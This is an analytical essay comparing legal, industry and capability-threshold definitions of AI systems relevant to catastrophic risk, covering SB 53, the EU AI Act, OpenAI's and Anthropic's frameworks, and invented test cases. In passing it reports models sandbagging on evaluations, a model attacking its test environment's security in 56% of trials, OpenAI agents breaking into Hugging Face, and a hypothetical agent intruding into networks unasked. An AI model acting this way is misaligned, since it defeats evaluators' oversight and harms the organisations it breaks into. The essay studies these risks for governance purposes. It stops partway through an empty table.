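European and international definitions are much broader. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses the same phrase in its 2024 definition of an AI incident.

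The European Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents for consultation in September 2025. In one of its examples of an indirect link, an AI system misreads a medical image, and a doctor relies on the result and gives the patient the wrong treatment. The system still counts as an indirect cause of the injury, even though the doctor's decision comes between them.

| Definition | Causal words | Smallest human toll | Human decision between system and harm |
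|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | "causing or enabling" | Mass casualties, with no number given | Allowed for weapons and cyber attacks |
| RAISE Act as first signed | "caused or materially enabled" | 100 dead or seriously injured | Allowed for weapons if it passes the three conditions |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | "materially contribute" | 51 dead or seriously injured | Allowed for weapons, mostly not for cyber attacks and other crimes |
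| EU serious incident | "directly or indirectly leads to" | One person dead or seriously harmed | Allowed |
| OECD AI incident | "directly or indirectly leads to" | One person injured | Allowed |

Neither the EU nor the OECD definition limits how indirect the link may be, and neither requires the AI system's part to be material. Read literally, both could cover a system that played a minor part in a very long chain of events. This is less of a problem than it would be in a rule that banned systems. The OECD's definition is meant to help governments collect comparable information, and unnecessary entries in a database do little harm. The EU's definition triggers reporting duties, and other parts of the act determine which providers have them.

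The two definitions differ on what starts the causal chain. The EU definition requires an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system. A chatbot that correctly explains how to grow a virus has not malfunctioned, so the definition covers this case only if the chatbot's answer counts as an incident. The OECD definition includes the *use* of AI systems, which covers deliberate misuse more clearly. It also includes a series of events and harm from more than one AI system, so it would easily cover the gang's attacks on 60 hospitals.

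Both definitions concern harm that has happened. The OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. California instead starts with a future risk and uses that risk to define some of its reportable incidents.

### Who decides what the words mean

New York's amended act and the Illinois law don't take effect until January 1, 2027, so no court can yet penalise anyone under them. California's law has been in force since the start of 2026, but only the state's attorney general can sue for its civil penalties, so judges have few opportunities to interpret "materially contribute".

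Older cases suggest how a judge might read SB 53's requirement of a material contribution. California courts have long used the "substantial factor" test in injury cases. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), an asbestos case, the state's Supreme Court held that a cause need only make a contribution that is more than negligible or theoretical. If a court applied that standard to SB 53, even modest help from a model could be material. The statute's instruction to construe it liberally also supports a broad reading. But a court might require a larger contribution under a law about catastrophes than in a case about one worker's illness.

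Regulators may be the first to clarify the causal wording. New York's new office for frontier AI can make rules to implement the act. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and must publish yearly summaries from January 2027, but these will be anonymized and aggregated.

Until then, the people who interpret the phrase are mostly the developers' own staff. They have to decide whether harm resulted from a catastrophic risk, and in New York and Illinois they will have 72 hours to report once they have facts that support a reasonable belief that it did. California allows 15 days from discovery. All three states require the report to explain why the event qualifies, so each report will contain some legal interpretation. However, all three also exempt these reports from public records laws. The Illinois auditors may see more of the companies' reasoning from 2028,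 when they will have access to unredacted safety frameworks and transparency reports.

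## Definitions by technical domain

A domain definition lists the subjects in which AI help or AI action could be catastrophic, and any AI system or risk that falls under one of them gets special treatment. Its main attraction is that it is easy to apply. Anyone can see within minutes that a program designs proteins, while a company's lawyers could argue for weeks about whether a model would "materially contribute" to a disaster. SB 53's list of conduct is partly such a list, since it names weapons and cyber attacks.

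People often write such a list by starting from possible disasters and working backwards to the routes that could lead to them, as Meta does. Grouping these routes by the knowledge they require produces a list of subjects, such as biology and computer security.

### The EU's list and the industry's list

Independent experts wrote the EU's list as part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that companies following the safety chapter always have to assess. All four are examples of "systemic risk", which the Act defines by several conditions:

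- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact comes from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from one model to the many products that use it.

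The definition of "systemic" risk has no minimum number of deaths, so a risk can be systemic without being catastrophic. A biased model that unfairly rejected millions of job applicants might qualify without killing anyone. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* mentions threats to fundamental rights alongside the code's four risks.

The condition about high-impact capabilities can also exclude a risk as it spreads to more models. Suppose that only the three best models can guide a novice through growing a virus, and two years later dozens of ordinary models can do it too. The danger has grown, but it no longer meets a literal reading of the condition because it isn't specific to the most advanced models. The code partly avoids this problem, because companies have to assess the four named risks anyway. But this requirement applies only to models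 that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which it currently presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's chairs say they expected the duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models may soon pass the threshold, and they want the duties limited to risks specific to the most advanced models.

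Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the safety frameworks of the Forum's members, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It describes an emerging industry consensus on three domains, and every member's framework covers at least two of them.

| Subject | EU code | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear": enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making them much easier for malicious actors or much more harmful | "Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Threats": making it easier to obtain or develop such weapons |
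| Computer attacks | "Cyber offence": enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems | "Advanced Cyber Threats": helping attackers find vulnerabilities, exploit them or attack critical infrastructure |
| Control of AI | "Loss of control": humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | "Advanced Autonomous Behavior Threats": AI systems act against human intentions or values, or rapidly improve themselves |
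| Manipulation | "Harmful manipulation": strategically distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do | Not listed |

Small differences in wording can change what a definition covers. The EU entry on weapons includes "accidents", so it arguably covers the gas leak at the AI-run chemical plant. California's definition probably leaves the leak out, and the Forum's entry doesn't cover it because that entry is about weapons.

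Both lists of subjects are already partly causal, because they include loss of control, which is a step towards disaster rather than a field of knowledge like chemistry.

Neither list determines which models a rule covers. A small protein-design program trained with little computing power falls under a listed subject but outside the EU duties on systemic risk. Other parts of the AI Act do select systems by subject. An AI system can count as "high-risk" because people use it in education, credit scoring or critical infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*.

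### Why these subjects?

The Forum lists four features that make a risk suitable for a company's safety framework. Deciding whether a risk has these features requires answering questions about causes and effects.

| Feature | What one has to find out |
|---|---|
| Heightened marginal risk | Does the model make the harm more likely than existing tools, such as search engines, already do? |
| Severity and scale | Would the harm be severe for many people, or cost tens of billions of dollars? |
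| Credibility | Is there a believable route from the model to the harm, even if it is an unlikely one? |
| Velocity and irreversibility | Could the harm happen too fast for anyone to respond, or be impossible to undo? |

AI models clearly make it easier for students to cheat on essays, but cheating is left off the list because no believable route leads from a fake essay to mass deaths. A virus is included because such a route exists, a few people could start the outbreak, and nobody could call the virus back. Both decisions depend on what would happen after the model gave its answer, and we can't learn that from the name of the subject.

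The feature of marginal risk also depends on the baseline, just as Meta's "net new" criterion does.

Samwald and colleagues use similar reasoning. Besides the conditions in the Act, they consider whether a risk grows with a model's capabilities or reach, whether it could outpace efforts to stop it, whether it could set off other risks, whether it would be hard to reverse, and whether a few people could trigger it.

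Besides causal reasoning, the EU list's drafters had to take account of international approaches, which the European Commission's *Recital 110* summarises. This explanatory passage of the Act mentions weapons, cyber attacks and problems of control, but also harmful bias and events that set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city. Neither bias nor chain reactions are among the code's four risks. The Forum likewise notes that many countries already recognise the risks on its list. Agreement makes a list easier to enforce across borders, but it favours dangers people already know about.

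A domain list records the results of an earlier causal analysis. Companies do not have to repeat the analysis for every model, but everyone who uses the list inherits any mistakes or gaps in that analysis.

### The case for a list

The argument for using a list rather than a causal definition has three premises:

1. People can apply a list before any harm has happened.
2. A list tells companies which experts they need and what those experts should test.
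3. A list spares companies an open-ended inquiry into everything that might go wrong.

**Applying a list before harm.** A list of technical domains is easy to apply to specialised software before any harm occurs. An official can tell that a protein-design program works in biology as soon as it is finished, without forecasting its effects. But general-purpose models answer questions about every subject, so even the harmless ones "work in biology". To identify the dangerous ones, a company has to apply the rest of the list entry, such as whether the model makes an attack much easier. That depends on who would use the model and how far they would get without it, and a causal definition depends on the same facts. In practice, companies usually measure the model's abilities instead.

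Testing before release may not be enough. According to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the EU's AI Office said in July 2026 that assessments of systemic risk can include data on how people use a model.

Where a field has experts, a company can use a list of risks by technical domain to choose who should test for each one. If it had to check for "any contribution to a catastrophe" instead, it wouldn't know whether to hire a virologist or an economist. Under the EU code, testers need both technical skill and knowledge of the field, which they might show with a relevant PhD, a published test of their own or three years of work in the area. The code also treats 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most tests.

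This works less well for loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum says that threats from autonomous behaviour have no historical precedent or established assessment methods, so there are few people with proven experience to hire.

Testing by subject can also miss a route to catastrophe that involves two subjects. Suppose a terrorist making a virus needs DNA from a company that screens its orders. The biologists find that a model can explain how to grow the virus, but they expect the screening to stop him. The security experts test whether the model can attack power grids, but don't think to test whether it can break into a small DNA supplier's ordering system. If it can, neither team has found the danger. However, the code calls for a multi-disciplinary understanding of each risk, which might catch the problem if the two teams talk.

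A list avoids an open-ended inquiry only if it is closed. A company with a closed list of three subjects can stop after testing those three, which keeps costs down and makes the work easy to audit. But stopping there is safe only if the list is complete.

### Routes that the lists leave out

Chin gives some reason to think that the standard list of catastrophic risks is incomplete. His study covers six, of which AI companies usually test for three: CBRN weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control. He adds gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk, partly because they combine characteristics in different ways and partly because people increasingly see them as credible catastrophes.

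The characteristics help explain why a list of subjects might miss such risks. Chin describes CBRN risk as intentional and direct, because an attacker uses a capable model and people die from the weapon. A company can work out which scientists to ask from the attacker's choice of weapon. But a catastrophe can also begin with a model that fails, or with small disruptions that reinforce one another. In Chin's example, AI causes mass unemployment, followed by political instability and the breakdown of society. This example is hard to assign to a subject because the AI systems might be doing accounting, driving and customer service.

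A gradual loss of control could also fall outside the EU entry with a similar name. If an economy came to depend on AI systems so heavily that switching them off would cause unacceptable harm, people would have lost control in practice. The entry might still not apply, because humans could reliably shut down each model.

The Forum's features make some of these omissions likely because they focus on harm that could be instantaneous or irreversible, and the Forum says such risks typically come without adequate warning. Slow environmental damage might be irreversible, but it would often give years of warning. Companies may reasonably want to handle slow risks by other means, but a definition of AI systems that matter for catastrophe should still cover those risks.

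Chin chose risks that researchers commonly discuss, so his additions show only that the standard list omits some well-known ones, not how likely these catastrophes are. His own list of six omits manipulation, which the EU includes. The EU's, the Forum's and Chin's lists cover seven subjects in total, but only three subjects appear on every list. Neither the EU's list nor the Forum's has an entry for military AI. Comparing lists can't reveal routes to catastrophe that nobody has thought of, and there is no way to count them.

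### Harmless work in a listed field

Lists can also be too broad. Knowing which mutations would help a virus escape the immune system is useful both to vaccine developers and to someone making a weapon. Security staff have to find the vulnerabilities in a program before they can fix them. Mondaq makes this point about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose skill with complex software lets it both find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic limited access to selected partners, partly to give defenders time to prepare.

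Narrowing the subject helps, but it has a drawback. Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI programs for biology could help someone make a weapon.

| Subject on the list | Programs covered | Dangerous programs covered | Share of covered programs that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,000 | 10 of 10 | 99% |
| Predicting how mutations change a virus | 50 | 8 of 10 | 84% |

The narrower subject spares 950 programs but misses two dangerous ones, and most of the programs it covers are still harmless. Narrowing it further would probably miss more of the dangerous ones. Anyone who wanted to list exactly the 10 dangerous programs would have to ask what each program could contribute to an attack.

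How much this matters depends on what the developers of a listed program have to do. If they only have to test it, a vaccine laboratory loses some time and money, but if they have to block all detailed questions about viruses, the laboratory loses a useful tool and the next vaccine might arrive later. Samwald and colleagues encourage methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful medical abilities, although they admit that such precision takes more work.

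The code's entries are also narrower than their titles. They cover the risk that a model enables an attack or accident, so a program that only helps design vaccines isn't included just because it deals with viruses. This is a good answer to the objection, but it adds a causal test to the subject matter.

Even a careful description of a technical domain leaves out who has access to a model, which affects how much the model could contribute to a catastrophe. The EU code addresses this by listing release strategy, number of users and level of human oversight among the factors that can make a risk worse.

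### Keeping a list open

Defenders of lists can answer the problem of missing routes in several ways, such as adding a catch-all clause. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk extends to "society as a whole", and its recital says that its examples are not exhaustive. A company therefore can't dismiss a danger just because it isn't listed.

Somebody has to decide what a catch-all covers. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act uses "systemic risk" to stand in for uncertainty about what these models will do, and leaves key decisions about its content to the companies that make them. He also argues that a system built on a risky model may escape meaningful oversight unless it falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. The code slightly reduces both problems. It lists four risks that companies can't leave out, and companies are also expected to consider the reasonably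 foreseeable ways others may build their models into software.

Another answer is to require companies to look for further risks. Suppose a company learns that thousands of banks use its model to make trading decisions. A financial crash isn't one of the EU code's four named risks, but the code also requires the company to list other possible risks, and economic security is among the examples it must consider. The company then has to examine how quickly a crash could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and what might make it more likely. The code suggests 37 possible sources of risk, including the number of business users and interactions with other AI models. If the company concludes that the risk is systemic, it has to write scenarios for it and assess it in the same way as the four named risks.

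This causal inquiry is fairly open-ended. A closed list spares companies that work, while companies required to search can find risks that the list missed, but no rule can offer both advantages in full. The code's compromise of detailed tests for the four known risks and a broader search for the rest seems sensible. Its main weakness is that the company does the searching and may prefer not to find anything. The AI Office can help by giving companies information about risks, which they have to take into account.

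The Forum has no equivalent duty, but it reports that some developers look for emerging risks, for example by studying how people use their models or consulting experts from unlisted fields. A company can then use the same four features to decide whether a new risk belongs in its framework.

The remaining answer is to revise the list regularly. The European Commission says in its questions and answers about the code that the AI Office will review the code at least every two years and may update it when the technology or the risks change, or in light of experience. The code's chairs recommended a similar schedule, with emergency updates in rare cases. Companies must also reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, so they may act on a new danger before the official list changes.

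Signatories don't have to accept a revised list. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will invite them to sign any updated code, and they can withdraw at any time. If the AI Office added a fifth risk, a company could refuse to sign the updated code. It would still have to comply with the Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2, 2026.

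The Forum sets no date for revising its taxonomy. It expects the list to change as evidence and expert agreement develop, and each member decides when to change its own framework. Meta, for example, added loss of control to its framework in April 2026, ten months after the Forum described an emerging consensus around autonomous behaviour.

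## Definitions by capability threshold

A capability threshold specifies how good at biology or hacking a model has to be before a company should treat it as dangerous, whereas a list of subjects only specifies what to test for. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), capability thresholds have become the most common kind of threshold for biological risk in company safety frameworks.

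### From a feared disaster to a test result

Making a threshold takes five steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives enough detail to follow all five for one threshold, its "High" level for biological weapons.

1. Choose a threat scenario. OpenAI's is a terrorist attack with a known biological agent by a group that no state supports.
2. Find the step where a lack of ability now stops the attackers. OpenAI points to expert knowledge and help with laboratory work.
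3. State the ability that would remove this limit. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the comparison is with someone who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021.
4. Choose tests that stand in for the ability. OpenAI can't ask novices to make a weapon, so it tests parts of the work across five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Some tests cover troubleshooting in the laboratory, and others check whether the model can order ingredients over the internet.
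5. Decide what counts as crossing. OpenAI sets "indicative" scores for its automated tests in advance, but these don't settle the matter. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and can ask for more, such as a study in a real laboratory. OpenAI's leaders then accept or reject its recommendations.

The first two steps are causal analysis. OpenAI tracks an ability only if someone can identify a causal pathway from it to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Any mistakes in that analysis carry over to the threshold, as they do to a domain list. If the main obstacle to an attack is obtaining the virus, for example, a model could teach a novice everything an expert knows without making an attack much more likely. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information alone may not be enough for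 someone who lacks a laboratory or dangerous materials. It recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards.

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, also began with a causal definition. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) reports that the definition covered large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without the model. This is the but-for test with the word "directly" added. But Anthropic then sorted its models into safety levels by what they could do. Kasirzadeh compares this to measuring something unobservable, such as a prisoner's risk of reoffending, through something observable, such as a criminal record. Such a measurement is valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if different evaluators get the same result.

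### The levels that companies use

OpenAI's short description of its two levels says that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could introduce new ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes known from novel weapons, and Anthropic's reports on individual models call these levels CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The entry below gives Google DeepMind's biological threshold as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in May 2025.

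| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, with suitable equipment, make a threat from start to finish "without human intervention" |
| OpenAI High, cyber security | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
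| OpenAI Critical, cyber security | Find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from "a high level desired goal" |
| OpenAI High, self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" |
| OpenAI Critical, self-improvement | Fully automate AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
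| Anthropic CB-1 | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic CB-2 | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to novel weapons |
| Google DeepMind, biology | "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", so that the actor becomes substantially more able to cause mass casualties |

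The three thresholds for helping people with little training are similar, but those for novel weapons differ more. A model meets Anthropic's threshold if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes could use it to do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must also be capable of at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it can enable an expert to develop such a weapon. A model that gave a good virologist the missing piece of a design, but couldn't replace a world-leading specialist, might therefore reach OpenAI's Critical threshold but not Anthropic's CB-2.

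The definitions of several of these abilities include a causal comparison. "Counterfactual assistance" means help that makes a difference to what the attacker can achieve. For CB-2, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's baseline for biology is 2021, before chatbots like ChatGPT. In both cases, testers have to estimate what people could have done without the model.

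### Two decisions in 2026

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical, the highest level, in cyber security. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra did meet the threshold, making it the first OpenAI model to do so.

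The published evidence came from three kinds of test. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. But Critical ability requires finding unknown flaws, and OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. So it built a second test from 20 serious flaws, made public between June and August, in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

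In the third kind of test, experts tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a malicious file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can break into well-protected software in ways nobody has seen before. It is weaker evidence that Astra can do this to "many" critical systems, because the announcement describes only a few targets. OpenAI also doesn't say how much the experts helped, although the threshold requires the model to work without human intervention. The final decision was a judgement about all the evidence together, as the fifth step allows.

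The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, concluded that its new safeguards were sufficient, and released the model on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

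For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In September, it also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model and gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

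Anthropic had revised its threshold for novel weapons on May 26, and the same evidence might have put Mythos 5 over the old one. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the old version was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one is about replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification. But a model can help a team a great deal without replacing such a specialist, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 in roughly those terms.

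Anthropic also found that the later Mythos 5.1 could not replace the expertise that CB-2 describes. Reviewers at MCNAIR found that most of the public evidence came from red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help out of a model. The model had failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance.

A finding like this is harder to establish than the one about Astra, for which one working attack on a well-protected browser is enough proof. Even a hundred failed attempts to get a weapon design from a model don't prove that it can't produce one. Kasirzadeh points out that red-teaming results depend on the testers' skill and creativity, which real attackers may exceed.

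### Why ability?

The main argument for defining dangerous systems by ability is that developers can measure ability before anyone gets hurt, by giving a model a set of problems and counting how many it solves. Nobody can observe a model's contribution to a catastrophe until the catastrophe happens, and forecasting it means guessing how many people want to cause one and how competent they are.

Frontier Model Forum makes this case by comparing four kinds of threshold.

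| Kind of threshold | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, such as a maximum probability of many deaths | Measures what people care about | Very uncertain estimates |
| Outcome, such as Meta's threat scenarios | Connects the model to real harm | Realistic scenarios are hard to write and test |
| Capability | Easier to measure than risk and closer to it than computing power | Measures risk only indirectly |
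| Compute | Easy to measure | More computing power doesn't always mean more risk |

OpenAI identified the danger of Astra before release and had time to strengthen its protections. If it had waited for evidence that Astra had contributed to a real attack, those protections would have come too late for the first victims.

A capability threshold with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, also covers all five equivalent models, even though each one seems to add no risk.

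### What ability leaves out

The most obvious objection is that a capability doesn't cause a catastrophe by itself. Someone who wants to do harm has to get access to the model, or the model has to tend to do harm without being asked. The model may also need permissions, such as internet access, and the victims' defences have to fail.

Suppose company A sells a fairly good hacking model to anyone who pays. Ten criminal groups a year use it to attack a power grid, each with a 2% chance of success. Company B has a much better model that would give each group a 50% chance, but it screens customers so well that only one group gets access every hundred years. We should expect 0.2 successful attacks a year with A's model and 0.005 with B's. A's model is 40 times as dangerous, but it is more likely to fall below a capability threshold because it is less capable.

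OpenAI's own tests show that a more capable model can be less inclined to misbehave. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems in a setting where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none, though Astra is the better hacker. OpenAI ran these tests without its usual cyber safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says that Astra wasn't involved, so the agents were not running on a model that OpenAI had rated Critical.

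One reply is that a capability threshold is only the first of two steps. According to the Frontier Model Forum's description of company practice, once a model crosses the threshold, the company asks whether safeguards make it safe enough to train further or release. At this stage, OpenAI asks whether malicious users could get past the model's refusals, whether monitoring would catch them in time, and whether the people with access are trustworthy. It also considers whether the model might cause harm on its own, for example because it doesn't reliably follow instructions or has access to too many tools.

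This is a good defence of the companies' procedures, but a weaker defence of defining dangerous systems by ability. In the second stage, a company assesses how a given system could bring about a disaster in its setting, which is also the test under a causal definition. A company that uses both stages uses ability to decide which models to examine and a causal test to decide what to do about them.

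Another reply is that everything except a model's ability can change quickly. A thief can copy its weights overnight, a user can find a trick that gets past its refusals, and an employee can give it the password to a power station's control system. Safeguards added after one of these events may come too late. This is a good reason to treat high ability as a warning, even when a model's current setting is safe.

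A system with fairly modest abilities can also be dangerous if people trust it with enough responsibility and access. Anthropic's policy has a "Capability or usage threshold" for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, even if they have only a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". These systems cross the threshold if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely, which is close to a causal definition. Two copies of one model could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold if one helps to train new models inside an AI company and the other writes advertisements.

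### When the tests are wrong

A test can miss a model's ability if the model refuses to answer or deliberately does badly (sandbagging), or if the testers lack the right tools. Suppose a threshold corresponds to solving 60% of a set of hacking problems, and a model solves 50%. Six months later, someone writes better software for running the model, and it solves 65%, crossing the threshold without any further training.

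OpenAI tries to avoid underestimating a model's abilities by testing a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best supporting software available. If it suspects that the model is deliberately underperforming, it can use a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities. It treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound, and a major change, such as letting users retrain the model, can require a new assessment. These precautions make OpenAI less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but they can't account for every tool invented later.

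Tests can also overstate a model's ability. The model may have seen the answers in training, or it may know a lot of virology but be little help to a novice in the laboratory, as the trial with 153 novices suggests. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift studies. But it admits that nobody yet knows exactly which combination is enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

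The Frontier Model Forum notes that every company's biological threshold requires "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and that there is no agreed measure of any of these. More testing won't settle what these words mean, so two companies could look at identical results and reach opposite conclusions. Anthropic says that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed its thresholds. That may be honest, but a regulator would find such a threshold hard to enforce, and the company deciding whether a model has crossed it has a commercial interest in the answer. Kasirzadeh argues for ways to hold developers responsible when they rate a dangerous model too low.

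### Computing power as a stand-in for a stand-in

Legislators have mostly avoided these arguments by setting thresholds for the number of operations used to train a model, at 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in California. These thresholds treat computing power as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for a possible contribution to catastrophe, so they can misclassify a system if either proxy is inaccurate.

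The case for a threshold based on computing power is mostly practical, since a developer can estimate how much a training run will use before it starts. There is also some reason to expect larger training runs to produce new abilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in computing power, so the increase determined when to test for danger, not whether a system counted as dangerous.

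One weakness of using computing power to measure ability is that training methods improve, so the same ability takes fewer operations each year. In a footnote to its current policy, Anthropic gives a hypothetical example in which efficiency improves threefold over a year. If that continued, an ability that needed 10^26 operations at first would need about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below both legal thresholds. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could lead to new abilities with less training than before.

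A model's capabilities also depend on what its developer trains it on. The commentator thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 rivals Anthropic's strongest models on many tests but is weaker at cyber attack and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it published for both models. A count of operations can't show whether a model has had such cyber or biological training.

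The tenfold gap between the EU and Californian figures also suggests that neither marks a known point where models become dangerous. OpenAI uses the legal compute thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law, but says there that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A threshold can also be relative, covering only models that are close to the best available. Suppose a law covers any model that scores within 10 points of the best model on a virology test. In 2026 the best model scores 60, so the law covers a model that scores 55. By 2028 the best model scores 90, and the law no longer covers the older one. The older model can still help an attacker as much as before, and by then it may be cheap enough for anyone to run. The EU's condition about "high-impact capabilities" has this problem.

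Supporters of a relative threshold could reply that the world adapts. This is partly true in cyber security, where defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws that an older one would have exploited. The reply is much less convincing for biology, because instructions for growing a dangerous virus will probably still be a threat years later, unless somebody has developed a vaccine or made the ingredients harder to get.

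The other reply is to use a fixed threshold, as OpenAI and Anthropic do by naming an ability and comparing it with the tools of a particular year. An older model then stays on the list however good its successors become. But the list keeps growing, so a regulator with limited staff may spend less time on the newest models, whose abilities are the least understood.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that Google has tried to limit this burden: it may adjust its security levels for a model that is not meaningfully different from other widely available models, if those other models have not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". This would spare Google from guarding an ability that is already widely available, but it makes the treatment of a dangerous ability depend on whether anyone has yet traced harm to it.

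## Eight systems sorted under each definition

Applying every definition to the same eight systems makes it easier to see where the definitions disagree. The systems are invented, though several resemble real ones.

1. The chatbot gives expert help on almost any subject. A weapon-maker follows its instructions for growing and releasing a virus, and millions of people die.
2. The biological design model is a small downloadable program that predicts which mutations would help a virus escape the immune system. A skilled team uses its predictions to alter a virus, which then causes a pandemic.
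3. The early-warning classifier sorts satellite signals into missile launches and harmless events, and sends the results to a nuclear early-warning centre. One night it mistakes a harmless signal for a launch, and the country's leaders fire back at an attack that never happened.
4. The agent finds flaws in outside networks and breaks in without anyone asking it to. It has entered a dozen companies so far but has hurt nobody.
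5. The recommender chooses posts for 200 million people and favours whatever they click on. During an epidemic it spreads false claims about a vaccine, and some of the people who refuse the vaccine die.
6. The grid software runs forty power grids, using a small AI model to balance supply and demand. A faulty update shuts down all forty in midwinter, and hundreds of thousands of people die without heating or clean water.
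7. The laboratory model is better at biology and hacking than any other model, but only 200 vetted employees of one AI company can use it. It runs on computers with no internet connection and has never done any harm.
8. The old model is a general-purpose model that anyone can download and that can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. Ten other downloadable models can do the same, but a terrorist happened to choose this one and started a pandemic.

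In the table, a system counts as having actually contributed if it passes the NESS test. Probable contribution is what a careful assessor would have expected before the event, compared with a world without AI. The domain list is the EU code's four risks, judged by subject alone. The capability thresholds are the AI companies' levels for biology and hacking.

| System | Actual contribution, after the event | Probable contribution, judged in advance | Domain list | Capability threshold |
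|---|---|---|---|---|
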